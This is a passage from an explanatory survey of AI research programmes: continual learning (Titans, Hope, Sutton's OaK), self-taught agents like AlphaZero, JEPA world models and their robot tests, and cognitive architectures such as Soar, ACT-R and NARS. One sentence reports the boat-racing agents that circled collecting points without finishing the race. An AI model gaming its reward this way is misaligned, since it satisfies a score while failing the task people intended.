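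The complete model, Hope, combines this chain with a version of Titans that also adjusts how it forms keys and values and how fast it learns. Behrouz and colleagues trained versions with up to 1.3 billion weights. The table shows average accuracy on the same eight tests of language and common sense.

| Model | 760 million weights, 30 billion tokens | 1.3 billion weights, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
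| Transformer | 50.1% | 53.4% |
| Titans | 51.7% | 56.8% |
| Hope | 52.3% | 58.0% |

The smaller gaps warrant caution. The 760-million-weight transformer scores 1.5 points higher here than in the *Titans* paper, which used the same number of tokens but a somewhat different mixture of text. That difference is larger than Titans' lead over its best rival in that paper. The larger gap at 1.3 billion weights is more convincing.

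Compressed memory also loses details that attention would keep. On two tests of recalling information from a text, Hope scored 65.9% and 41.9%, while the transformer scored 71.4% and 67.3%. A version of Hope that keeps full attention did about as well as a transformer at finding hidden items in long texts.

To test continual learning, Behrouz and colleagues converted Llama 3 models, including one with 8 billion weights, to the multi-speed design and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The converted models learned to sort text, such as customers' questions to a bank, into a growing number of categories. They beat elastic weight consolidation and an unconverted Llama that relied on its context window. In another test, the models had to learn to translate two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. The context-only model did far worse than when it learned each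 language separately. Hope, with three added levels of memory, nearly matched the context-only model's scores from learning the languages separately.

This is better evidence of lasting learning than anything reported for Titans, because what the model learned first survived a second period of learning. But it is still far short of a career's worth of experience. Behrouz and colleagues say that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved" in general, and they regard some forgetting as a natural consequence of limited capacity. In September 2026, *VisionHOPE* adapted Hope's self-adjusting part to images and added a control on the size of its updates to keep them stable. Its results are for images, so they do not replicate the language results.

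No released frontier model is publicly known to use Titans or Hope, but companies disclose so little about their architectures that a model could use either without outsiders knowing.

### Oak Lab and the big world hypothesis

Sutton wants every part of an agent to learn continually, with no separate training phase. In 2026, he and his former student Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab in Toronto. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes his view that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas.

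Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* starts from the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. It concludes that an agent's knowledge is always an approximation and needs constant updating, even if the world never does anything new. Suppose a shop sells 100 cups of coffee a day in winter and 200 in summer, but can store only one forecast. If it fixes the forecast at the average of 150, it will be wrong by 50 every day. A forecast that follows recent sales will be close to right except when the season changes.

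A shop that could store two forecasts and look up the date would not need to keep learning. The strength of the big world hypothesis as an argument for continual learning therefore depends on how much of the relevant world fits into a model and its context window. Sutton and Javed are right that no model can hold everything, but whether a frontier model already holds enough for most human work is a separate, practical question.

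In Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), Sutton summarizes OaK, his proposed design, as a reinforcement learning agent that builds a model of the world and uses it to plan. Every part of the agent learns continually. Each weight has its own step size, which sets how far the weight moves in response to an error, and the agent learns these step sizes too. In principle, a weight that holds a stable fact could then change slowly while one that tracks the weather changes quickly.

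The agent creates its own abstract ideas by running these processes at the same time:

1. It learns which actions lead to reward.
2. It builds new features, or ways of describing its situation, from existing ones and ranks them.
3. It turns each highly ranked feature into a subproblem.
4. It learns an option for each subproblem, which is a way of behaving that continues until some stopping point.
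5. It learns to predict where each action and option will lead.
6. It plans with these predictions, keeps track of how useful everything has been, and discards what is not worth keeping.

For example, a household robot might develop a feature for being next to a door. The subproblem would be to reach a door, and the option would be the walking behaviour that gets the robot there. Once the robot can predict that this option takes it from the kitchen table to the hall in about ten seconds, it can plan a route through the house without considering each step. Being at the end of a hall could then become a feature for larger plans.

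Nobody has yet demonstrated the whole loop. Sutton thinks some parts depend on reliable continual deep learning and on methods for learning how to learn, which do not yet exist. For another part, he has many ideas but no specific proposal. According to Sequoia Capital, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The published experiments do not establish this. The 100-object experiment and the ImageNet tasks measured plasticity and did not show that a network could keep an old skill without practising it. In the first, the network kept training on its old data, and in the second, each test covered only the latest pair of objects.

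Sutton and Javed also call synthetic data "a big mistake". Their objection follows from the big world hypothesis, since an agent trained on a simulator's output can learn only about the simulator's simpler world. Mathematics doesn't fit this argument well, because a proof checker doesn't simplify mathematics the way a driving simulator simplifies a road. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has produced some of the largest recent gains in AI. The Decoder reports that Sutton also argued in June that generative AI cannot evaluate its own outputs and so cannot make real discoveries. OpenAI's model solved hundreds of open mathematical problems in October, which is strong evidence against the claim about discoveries, even though outside checkers confirmed many of the proofs.

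Oak Lab aims to build an agent with a trillion parameters that keeps learning on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*. The lab has not yet published a system of that size.

### Silver's programme and AlphaZero

David Silver, a former student of Sutton's who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, wants to train AI without any human data. He left the company in January 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence and had raised more than $1 billion by April. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by his investors Huang and Lin, describes the planned system as a "superlearner" that will acquire all its knowledge through its own experience, with no pretraining or imitation. Silver's reason, quoted in Physics World (2025), is that giving a machine the knowledge humans already have does not answer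 the deepest question, "how it can learn for itself to solve problems".

The main precedent is AlphaZero, which Silver's team introduced in 2017. AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, without examples of human play, and beat the strongest specialised programs. Its network takes a position and produces two outputs, a probability for each move and a prediction of the final result. A search program uses these to explore possible continuations and chooses a move. AlphaZero plays both sides of the game in this way. After each game, training adjusts the network to reduce this error for each position:

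(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here *v* is the predicted result and *z* is the actual one, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The sum covers the legal moves, where *p* is the network's probability for each move and π is the share of the search that went to it. If the network gave a move 10% but 60% of the search went to it, training raises the 10% towards 60%. The next search starts from better estimates, so it finds better moves, which further improve the network. The opponent improves at the same rate as the learner.

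AlphaZero is strong evidence that human examples are unnecessary in games like chess and Go. The rules of these games provide a perfect simulator and determine who won. The simulator can run millions of games quickly and start again after every mistake. A scientist or a manager has none of these advantages. If a laboratory experiment takes a day, a million run one after another would take more than 2,700 years. Much of their work may also have no agreed measure of success, and some mistakes are permanent.

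Scores that people write for open-ended tasks can also be wrong. In an early OpenAI experiment with a boat-racing game, described in Transformer, the agents drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Adam Marblestone, the former DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that models trained on human text start out with something close to ordinary human values, which a system that learned only from its own rewards would lack. Language is a further difficulty, because an agent might rediscover a law of physics by experiment but could learn that English speakers call a dog a "dog" only from people or from records of what they say.

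Huang and Lin say that the superlearner will learn in "a world built to teach it", which suggests that Ineffable intends to close part of this gap with simulation. Sutton's hypothesis implies that such a world would always be too simple. Both programmes rely on learning from experience, but they may differ on where that experience should come from. Ineffable could answer the objection by showing that an agent trained in its artificial world quickly becomes competent in the real one. It has not announced such a result and has no product yet.

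### Could notes and frequent retraining be enough?

The main reply to all these programmes is that a machine can improve with experience even if its weights don't change during use. The model can keep notes about its current work, and the developer can train new versions on what happened in earlier work. Companies already do much of this. *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup* describes how makers of AI coding tools train on people's interactions with their products and regularly release improved models. Malde, whose company Trajectory wants to offer this kind of training to other businesses, considers it a core reason for the tools' rapid success. But he says that between releases a model will still "make the same mistakes today" that it made yesterday.

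Fixed weights have practical advantages too. One copy of a model can serve every customer. Storing a separate copy of a 100-billion-weight model for each of a million customers would require 200 petabytes at 2 bytes per weight, although storing only the changes to each copy could require much less. A developer can also test a fixed model before releasing it, whereas a model that keeps learning may stop behaving as it did in the tests.

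Retraining works best for lessons that many customers share. It does little for a company that wants a model to learn its own procedures but won't give the developer its data. Notes can help such a company, but only with lessons that someone can put into words. An experienced editor, for example, may know at once that a paragraph is wrong but be unable to write a rule that would let a newcomer see it.

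On present evidence, notes and retraining are well ahead of the other approaches. Developers use both with frontier models, and better memory alone greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games. The largest test described here of a design that changes a language model's weights during use involved 8 billion weights and a handful of tasks. AlphaZero's method has succeeded at a much higher level, but only in games. However, the results from frontier models come from tasks that last hours or days, while the case for continual learning is mainly about what happens over months. A fair comparison would give the same job to a model with notes, a model whose weights keep changing and a new human employee, then measure how much each had improved after six months.

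## World models: predicting consequences before acting

A world model is an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, usually in response to an action. An agent that has one can predict the results of a plan before acting and drop the plan if they look bad. AlphaZero didn't have to learn a world model for chess, because the rules specify what each move does, but a robot in a kitchen has to learn what happens when it pushes a cup.

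### Planning with a world model

Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, define a world model as a system that estimates

p(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

A world model takes the present state s and an action a, and outputs probabilities for the next state, the next observation o and the reward r. The state summarises whatever matters for the future. The model usually has to infer it from a history of observations and actions, because a single observation can leave out part of it. For example, one photograph doesn't show how fast a ball is moving. Many world models produce only some of these outputs. By this definition, AIXI's weighted set of programs is a world model, though no computer can run it.

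Suppose a robot has to push a box from position 2 to position 5 in two pushes, and its model predicts that each push moves the box a distance equal to the push's strength. Pushes of 1 and 1 would leave the box at 4, 2 and 2 at 6, and 1 and 2 at 5. The robot chooses the last plan but carries out only the first push. If the box slides to 3.5 instead of 3, the robot plans again from 3.5. Replanning after every step or two, known as model predictive control, stops small errors in the model from building up.

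A real robot has too many possible plans to list. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of random action sequences, predicts the outcome of each, keeps the best few and draws the next batch close to them. After several rounds it returns the average of the best sequences.

An agent can also train inside its world model by reinforcement learning and then act without using the model, as the Dreamer agents do. DeepMind's MuZero learned a model that predicts only the quantities its search needs, and it reached superhuman play in several games without access to their rules.

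### Models that generate pixels

Google's Genie 3 turns a text prompt into a photorealistic scene that an agent can move through. Transformer reports that agents can stay in such a scene for only a few minutes and can do little more than walk around and jump. World Labs, Fei-Fei Li's company, wrote that the output of both Genie 3 and World Labs' own real-time video model is limited to "what a viewer would see, not what is". For example, a generated city may look perfect from above but stop being coherent when someone tries to drive through it.

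In September 2026, World Labs announced a larger model in *Atlas* (unrelated to the memory design ATLAS). The model places each input image at a position in three-dimensional space and generates new views consistent with those images, including up to a minute of video. World Labs says the model's performance improves with more training computation and expects this to continue.

In one of the company's examples, Atlas generated an aerial view from a single ground-level photograph, with an accurate garden but invented surroundings. Adding a second photograph corrected the cottage next to the garden, and adding a third corrected the main house. A film-maker may accept invented buildings, but a robot planning a route must be able to distinguish them from the accurate parts of the scene.

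### JEPA: predicting a representation

Yann LeCun, then at Meta, proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) in 2022. Its encoder turns each observation into a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding. Its predictor then estimates the representation of what comes next, without having to produce an image.

In a film of a ball rolling past a tree, a model that predicts pixels has to predict where every leaf will be, although nobody can foresee how the leaves will flutter. A JEPA encoder can keep the ball's position and speed and omit the leaves.

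Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, give the simplest version of the training objective. LeCun is one of the authors. With zₜ = enc(oₜ) as the representation of the current frame and ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(zₜ, aₜ) as the prediction, the error is

‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖²

To plan, the agent encodes a picture of the goal and looks for actions that it predicts will lead to a final representation as close as possible to the goal's.

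Leaving out what is hard to predict can be dangerous. Suppose a pedestrian is equally likely to step left, coded as −1, or right, coded as +1. The single prediction with the lowest squared error is 0, a pedestrian who does neither. The encoder can lower the error further by not recording the direction, but a driver needs to consider both possibilities. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes a JEPA variant that predicts a range of futures, but researchers have so far studied it only in theory and on toy problems.

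### Collapse to a constant

Prediction error alone is a bad training objective for a JEPA. If the encoder maps every frame to (0, 0) and the predictor always outputs (0, 0), the error is zero, but the representations contain no information about the frames. This failure is called collapse. A model that predicts pixels can't fail this way, because its targets are the actual pixels, which training doesn't change.

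One remedy is to take an encoder that someone has already trained and freeze it, as a model called DINO-WM does. The representation can't collapse, but it also can't adapt to the task. Meta's V-JEPA 2 used a different remedy when it learned to fill in missing parts of videos:

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

Here y is the whole clip, x is the clip with patches removed, and Δ marks where the missing patches were. E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and Ē is a copy of the encoder whose weights are a slow-moving average of E's. The stop-gradient, sg, treats the target as fixed during training, so the encoder can't reduce the error by pulling the target towards the prediction. A collapsed encoder would still have zero error. The moving average and stop-gradient only make training unlikely to produce one, and Maes and colleagues note that the theory of why they work is limited.

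LeWorldModel instead adds a penalty for representations that don't vary enough:

‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ SIGReg(Z)

Z is a batch of representations, and λ, normally 0.1, sets the weight of the SIGReg penalty. SIGReg, from Balestriero and LeCun's *LeJEPA* (2025), projects the batch onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far each projection is from a standard bell curve. It relies on a theorem of Cramér and Wold, which shows that two distributions are the same if their projections match in every direction. If every frame had the same representation, each projection would be a single spike and the penalty would be large.

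This method prevents collapse with one setting to tune, while the closest earlier method needed six. It is less clear whether a bell curve, or Gaussian, is the right target. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) proves that the method recovers the hidden variables of a world, up to a linear transformation, if and only if those variables are Gaussian. Many variables, such as whether a door is locked, are not. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) finds that SIGReg doesn't reach its target in practice and conflicts with the other part of LeJEPA's objective. On a large image collection, the paper's looser penalty matched LeJEPA's accuracy with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data.

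### V-JEPA 2 on robot arms

The best evidence that a JEPA can control a physical machine comes from *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025). The team trained an encoder with about a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video, which shows how things move but contains no motor commands. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million weights on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm, together with the arm's movements. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, controlled arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data, without further training or rewards.

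They compared it with Octo, which imitates demonstrations, and with a version of Nvidia's Cosmos, which plans by generating video. Each laboratory made ten attempts at each task.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 | Cosmos, lab 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
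| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% | 60% | – |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% | 70% | – |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% | 50% | 0% |

V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose an action and Cosmos took four minutes. "From Generation to Simulation" calls this a 15-fold advantage, but V-JEPA 2-AC also evaluated ten times as many candidates, so it was about 150 times as fast per candidate. A pick-and-place attempt has 18 steps, so planning one takes about five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and 72 minutes with Cosmos. This strongly supports LeCun's view that planning in pixels is wasteful. It is weaker evidence that pixel models can't plan well, because Cosmos was limited to fewer candidates. Assran and colleagues also believed they were the first to report using Cosmos for robot control.

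The robot did less planning than these results may suggest. In the comparison with Cosmos, both models planned only one action ahead. For pick-and-place, people had already broken the task into steps by supplying pictures of the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place, and the system switched from one picture to the next on a fixed schedule. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. They list longer plans as an unsolved problem because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length.

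### Small models and brittle plans

LeWorldModel has only 15 million weights and trains on one graphics card in a few hours. It completes a plan in under a second, up to 48 times as fast as DINO-WM. To test whether its predictions reflect physics, researchers altered recorded scenes. The model's prediction error rose sharply when an object jumped to a random place, but the rise was small and not statistically significant when an object changed colour.

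*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common set of tests for such models. On Push-T, in which an agent pushes a block into position, LeWorldModel succeeded 94% of the time, DINO-WM 92%, and an agent that only imitates experts 75%. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, the imitator succeeded 84% of the time, ahead of LeWorldModel at 72% and just behind DINO-WM at 86%.

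Changes in appearance hurt planning far more than the earlier colour test would suggest. In a separate set of Push-T trials, LeWorldModel succeeded 50.8% of the time with the normal display, 12% with a differently coloured agent and 6% with a differently coloured background. Recolouring the background doesn't change the physics, so the model had not separated appearance from physics. The size of its prediction errors was also a poor predictor of whether a plan would work.

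A plan can also fail because of the search, so a planning score measures both the world model and the search, just as a language model's score with a harness measures both the model and the harness. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that these models take in actions in blocks of five, and that the actions in their training data vary mostly between blocks, not within them. The standard planner draws all five actions independently, so they tend to cancel out, and the variance of a block's average is only a fifth of a single action's variance. Making one decision per block raised success in all nine combinations of model and task. The paper attributes 55% of the reported failures to the search, with a lower bound of 38% at 95% confidence.

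### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and is executive chairman of AMI Labs, a Paris company that wants to build general world models that respond to actions. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), the company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, and in June it had about a dozen people and no product. In September, Begeek's *World models* (2026) reported that even some partners and suppliers of world-model companies didn't know exactly what the companies were working on. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, quotes Michael Rabbat of AMI Labs as saying the company is in a "research and building phase".

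Rabbat worked on V-JEPA 2 at Meta. "LeWorldModel" and "stable-worldmodel" list LeCun under New York University and no author under AMI Labs. The public evidence for AMI Labs' approach therefore comes mainly from Meta and universities, and the company has yet to show a system of its own that goes beyond that work.

### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun calls it "simply false" that scaling up language models will produce human-level intelligence. Some premises of his argument are stronger than others.

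His first argument is that language models "are limited to the discrete world of text", as he told MIT Technology Review in an interview quoted by Tech Times. Perception and movement are easy for people and hard for machines, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. People also rarely write down physical details such as the exact force needed to lift an egg. This is a good reason to doubt that text alone could train a capable robot. But the leading models now also take images, and text records a great deal about causes, plans and intentions, so models may need little else for work done on a computer.

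His next premise is that the world is too unpredictable for a model to generate every detail. The V-JEPA 2 experiments support this for robots. It applies less well to language, because words are already abstract: "the ball rolled past the tree" leaves out the leaves. A generative model also doesn't have to predict a single future, since it can give probabilities to several. It does use capacity on details that don't matter, and how much this problem shrinks with scale is an empirical question.

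LeCun has also long argued that errors compound when a model generates one token at a time, much as a small error rate per move ruins a long Tower of Hanoi solution. The argument assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. Reasoning models often notice and correct mistakes, and a harness can check each step, as in the system that solved the 20-disk puzzle. Errors also compound when world models predict many steps ahead, and observing the real outcome lets them correct course.

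Finally, LeCun says that language models cannot truly reason or plan and "can't predict the consequences of their actions". Recent results have weakened this premise more than his others. GPT-6 Astra, which kept symbolic notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games, could hardly have played them so efficiently without predicting what its moves would do. Those games are small, though, and the agent sees the whole grid exactly, which is not true of physical tasks such as pouring tea.

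Even if every premise of LeCun's argument were true, its conclusion would apply only to scaling up pure text predictors. Frontier systems already add reinforcement learning, images, tools and external memory. World models can also be combined with language models. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model, and the combined system scored 84.0% on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about videos. That was the best result at the time for a model of its size. LeCun's case is therefore strongest as an argument about what robots need, but it doesn't show that a system built around a language model can't acquire it.

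### Do language models form world models on their own?

In 2022, researchers trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without ever showing it the board or telling it the rules. According to Transformer, the model's internal activity represented the board, and the model used this representation to play. Learning to predict moves was enough to produce a simple world model, presumably because the legal moves depend on where the pieces are.

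A later experiment had a different result. Researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn driving directions in New York City, and the models learned to predict the next turn almost perfectly, but the map implied by their internal representations was full of nonsensical routes and physically impossible streets. A model with a bad map can still predict ordinary journeys well if those journeys rarely pass through the parts that are wrong. The errors matter when a road closure forces the driver to take an unusual route.

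More recent work supports both findings. In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which language models internally represent the states of objects, spatial relations and simple physical regularities, but they stress that next-token training does not force these representations to be consistent. "stable-worldmodel" cites a 2026 analysis by Ziming Liu and colleagues, in which sequence models accurately fitted the paths of physical systems without recovering the laws behind them. Similarly, someone could predict a planet's position from the shape of its orbit without knowing anything about gravity.

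These experiments test whether a model's weights contain a world model. A language model can also write one as a program. In the Schema harness, GPT-5.6 Sol followed a procedure designed by researchers, worked out the rules of each ARC-AGI-3 game and wrote them as code. The program takes a state and an action and returns the next state, so it is a world model in the strict sense. In practice, this ability may matter more than whether the weights contain an orderly model of the world, at least where a short program can describe the environment, which nobody has achieved for a crowded street.

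### The FLUX study

Alaswad and colleagues also ran a direct contest. They invented a two-player game, FLUX, so that it could not have been in any language model's training data. The game starts with five cells containing 2, 1, 3, 1 and 2. On each turn a player doubles one cell or halves it, rounding down, and a cell that reaches zero disappears. One player, the Shrinker, wins when only one cell is left, and the other, the Amplifier, wins when the total exceeds 20. If neither happens by move 15, the Shrinker wins if fewer than three cells remain, and otherwise the Amplifier wins.

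A language model converted the game's written rules into an exact simulator. A reinforcement learning agent then played 30,000 training games in it and built a table of how good each action was in the positions it met. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the written rules and the current board on every turn. Each model played the trained agent 100 times in each role.

The trained agent won 79.0% of the 600 games and the language models won 11.3%. The other 9.7% were recorded as invalid moves. The paper's account is unclear, because it also says a random legal move replaced each invalid one, so these games should have had a winner.

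The same agent also played 1,000 games in each role against two simpler opponents, one that moved at random and one that followed a hand-written rule that looked one move ahead. Their results are a useful comparison for the headline figure.

| Opponent of the trained agent | Wins as Shrinker | Wins as Amplifier |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 1.2% | 10.5% |
| Language models, average | 9.3% | 13.3% |
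| One-move rule | 0% | 100% |

The language models played badly, doing little better than chance as Amplifier, a role in which a simple rule won every time. The trained agent was not an expert player either. When it played Shrinker, it lost all 1,000 games to that rule. It had been trained only against random moves and against itself.

The contest mainly compared an agent that had practiced the game with language models that had not. A person who had just read the rules would probably also lose to someone with 30,000 games behind them, and that loss wouldn't show that the beginner lacked a world model. Alaswad and colleagues say that both sides received identical information and that lack of training on the game was not the main bottleneck, but their experiment can't rule it out because none of the language models was trained on the game. They attribute the losses to a failure to track the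 state, but the models saw the current board on every turn. The winning agent looked up its moves in a table and predicted nothing during play.

Alaswad and colleagues acknowledge that a single simplified game can't establish a general result, and they call the study an illustration rather than proof that world-model agents are better. The language models were also old by the time the paper appeared in May 2026. A more informative test would let a current model practise in the simulator, which was itself written by a language model, or use it to search ahead before each move.

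## Cognitive frameworks with explicit knowledge and rules

A cognitive architecture is a fixed design of memories and processes meant to produce intelligent behaviour across many tasks, often modelled on the human mind. It keeps most of its knowledge in an explicit form, like the rules of a game that a language model has written as a program. Anyone can read such a program and correct a single line. Soar, ACT-R, NARS and OpenCog Hyperon are open-source cognitive architectures.

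### The Common Model of Cognition

In 2017, John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom set out what Soar, ACT-R and Sigma had in common. They called the result a standard model of the mind, and it later became the Common Model of Cognition. It included only what the three designs shared. De los Riscos and colleagues contrast it with an earlier "generic architecture" by Ben Goertzel and others, which combined parts from many designs to be complete.

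In the Common Model, working memory holds the present situation and the agent's goals. Procedural memory holds skills, usually as rules of the form "if this is true, do that". Declarative memory holds facts, such as "Paris is the capital of France". It may also hold episodes, such as "I was in Paris in May", though some designs store these separately. The agent compares its rules with the contents of working memory and selects one action, which may change working memory, look up a fact or start a movement. In a human, this cycle repeats about 20 times a second.

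| System | Present situation | Skills | Facts | Past episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soar | Working memory | Rules | Semantic memory | Episodic memory, made of snapshots of working memory |
| ACT-R | A few buffers holding one item each | Rules | Declarative memory | The same declarative memory |
| NARS | High-priority items in a network of concepts | The same network | The same network | The same network |
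| Hyperon | High-importance items in a graph | Programs in the same graph | The same graph | The same graph |
| Language-model agent | Context window | Weights and harness code | Weights and notes | Saved transcripts |

In 2021, Andrea Stocco and colleagues tested the Common Model against brain scans of 200 people doing seven kinds of task. Its pattern of connections accounted for activity across brain regions better than the alternatives they tried. This supports the model as a description of human cognition, but a machine might not need to be divided into the same parts.

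### Soar: learning a rule from an impasse

Laird, Rosenbloom and Allen Newell began Soar at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1980s. It treats behaviour as a series of choices between operators, which are actions the agent could take. Suppose a delivery robot is at a junction with a parcel for the east wing and 80% of its battery left. Soar's cycle has three main steps:

1. **Propose.** All the rules that match working memory fire together. Here they propose two operators, "turn left" and "turn right".
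2. **Select.** Soar looks for preferences between the operators, which come from other rules.
3. **Apply.** More rules carry out the selected operator by changing working memory or sending a command to the motors.

This robot has no rule that prefers either direction, so it reaches an impasse at the second step. Soar opens a substate, a separate workspace for resolving the impasse, and runs the same cycle there to simulate each turn. The simulation shows that left leads to the east wing and right leads away from it. The substate returns a preference for left, and the original cycle continues.

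Soar then learns a new rule by a process called chunking. It traces which parts of the original situation the reasoning depended on and makes them the rule's conditions, as in "at this junction, with a parcel for the east wing, prefer left". The battery level is not a condition because the reasoning never used it. Next time, the robot turns left without repeating the reasoning.

Chunking can work after one experience, and it leaves the old rules unchanged, so it avoids catastrophic forgetting. But it only speeds up conclusions the agent could already reach. For example, if a robot's map is wrong, the new rule based on it will be wrong too.

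The best-known demonstration is TacAir-Soar, which flew simulated US military aircraft in a 48-hour exercise in 1997. It could fly most kinds of missions and respond to new orders in flight, but it relied on more than 5,000 rules written by people. A later Soar robot, Rosie, learned dozens of simple games and puzzles from spoken or written instructions. Rosie is better evidence of generality because its teachers did not have to program each game, but the games were small and the language was restricted.

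### ACT-R: retrieving a fact by activation

ACT-R, which John Anderson and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon, is a theory of human thought as well as a program. A good ACT-R model has to reproduce people's delays and mistakes along with their successes.

Suppose someone sees "7 × 8" on a screen. A rule fires and requests the product from declarative memory. Memory returns the matching fact with the highest activation. A second rule then reads the answer and triggers the typing of "56".

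A fact's basic activation, B, depends on how often and how recently the person has used it:

B = ln(Σ t^(−0.5))

The sum covers each past use, and t is the number of seconds since that use. If the person used the fact 4 and 100 seconds ago, the terms are 0.5 and 0.1, so B = ln 0.6, or −0.51. The full formula adds random noise and activation from the context. Because of the noise, the probability of retrieval rises smoothly with activation. The table leaves out the context and assumes a noise setting of 0.4 and a 50% chance of retrieval at an activation of −1.

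| Past uses of the fact | Sum | B | Chance of retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 100 seconds ago | 0.6 | −0.51 | 77% |
| 100 seconds ago only | 0.1 | −2.30 | 4% |
| The first two uses, an hour later | 0.033 | −3.41 | 0.2% |

Activation also determines speed. Retrieval takes F × e^(−B) seconds, where F is a constant that researchers fit to the data. If F is 0.3, the first fact takes half a second. Each rule takes another 0.05 seconds, so the person starts typing after about 0.6 seconds.

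Researchers have fitted ACT-R models to human results in hundreds of studies, on tasks from memorising lists to driving. The memory formula also has independent support. Anderson and Lael Schooler found in 1991 that the chance of a word appearing in a *New York Times* headline depended on its past appearances in much the same way that a memory's availability in the formula depends on its past use. A memory that follows the formula therefore keeps information available roughly in proportion to how likely it is to be needed.

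Anderson's theory also led to tutoring software that follows a student's steps through a problem. John Pane and colleagues tested an algebra course built around one of these tutors in 147 American schools. The course had no significant effect in the first year, but in the second it raised high-school scores by about 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 58th. The trial tested the whole course, so it can't show how much the theory contributed.

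A good fit to human data can be less impressive than it looks, because researchers usually write the rules for each task and adjust constants such as F afterwards. Language models can now also compete at predicting behaviour. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models in almost every experiment. Most of those specialised models covered a single kind of task, so the study did not test the language model against ACT-R as a whole. ACT-R still has the advantage that researchers can identify which step causes a delay.

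### NARS: reasoning from limited evidence

Pei Wang designed NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, for an agent that never has enough knowledge or time. This is almost the reverse of AIXI. In NARS, every belief is open to revision and has two numbers:

frequency = w⁺/w

confidence = w/(w + k)

Here w is the amount of evidence, w⁺ is the amount that supports the belief, and k is a constant, usually 1. If nine out of ten frogs have been green, the belief that frogs are green has a frequency of 9/10 = 0.9 and a confidence of 10/11 = 0.91. After 90 green frogs out of 100, the frequency is still 0.9, but the confidence is 0.99. With k = 1, confidence measures how stable the frequency is. One more frog would put the frequency between 9/11 and 10/11 in the first case, and between 90/101 and 91/101 in the second.

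Suppose someone asks NARS whether Fritz is green. In each cycle, NARS picks a task at random, favoring those with higher priority, and combines it with a related belief. It might combine "Fritz is a frog" (frequency 1, confidence 0.9) with "frogs are green" (frequency 0.9, confidence 0.91). Its deduction rule multiplies the two frequencies to get a frequency of 0.9 for "Fritz is green", then multiplies that by both confidences to get a confidence of 0.74. NARS stores this conclusion, lowers the priority of what it has just used, and starts another cycle. Each cycle takes a short, roughly constant time, so NARS can give its best answer so far whenever someone interrupts it.

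If another observer has seen five frogs and only one was green, NARS can pool the evidence. The frequency becomes 10/15 = 0.67 and the confidence 15/16 = 0.94. SingularityNET, Goertzel's organisation, uses this part of Wang's logic in its agents. According to SingularityNET, the rule combines two views only if their evidence is independent, and otherwise keeps the one with higher confidence. Ten websites that copied the same claim would therefore not make it more certain.

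The published tests of NARS are small. In 2023, Ali Beikmohammadi and Sindri Magnússon compared a version called ONA with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, in simple simulated environments. ONA was competitive, especially where actions had uncertain results. Another project used ONA to reason about events that a neural network had detected in street video. These results show that the logic can run in real time and guide action, but the tasks were far simpler than those frontier models perform.

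### OpenCog Hyperon: several methods sharing one graph

Hyperon is the latest in a line of systems that Goertzel began in the 1990s, one of which became the open-source project OpenCog in 2008. In *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues describe a nearly complete rewrite of OpenCog, which was hard to use and did not scale well. They believe general intelligence needs many interacting methods and that designs centred on language models will not be enough.

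Hyperon stores its knowledge in a graph called the AtomSpace. An ordinary graph links one item to another, as in "Fritz is a frog". In the AtomSpace, a link can also connect to another link, so the graph can record that Anna believes that Fritz is a frog. The same graph stores programs written in Hyperon's language, MeTTa. A program can therefore examine and rewrite its own rules, which would be much harder if they were written in Python outside the graph.

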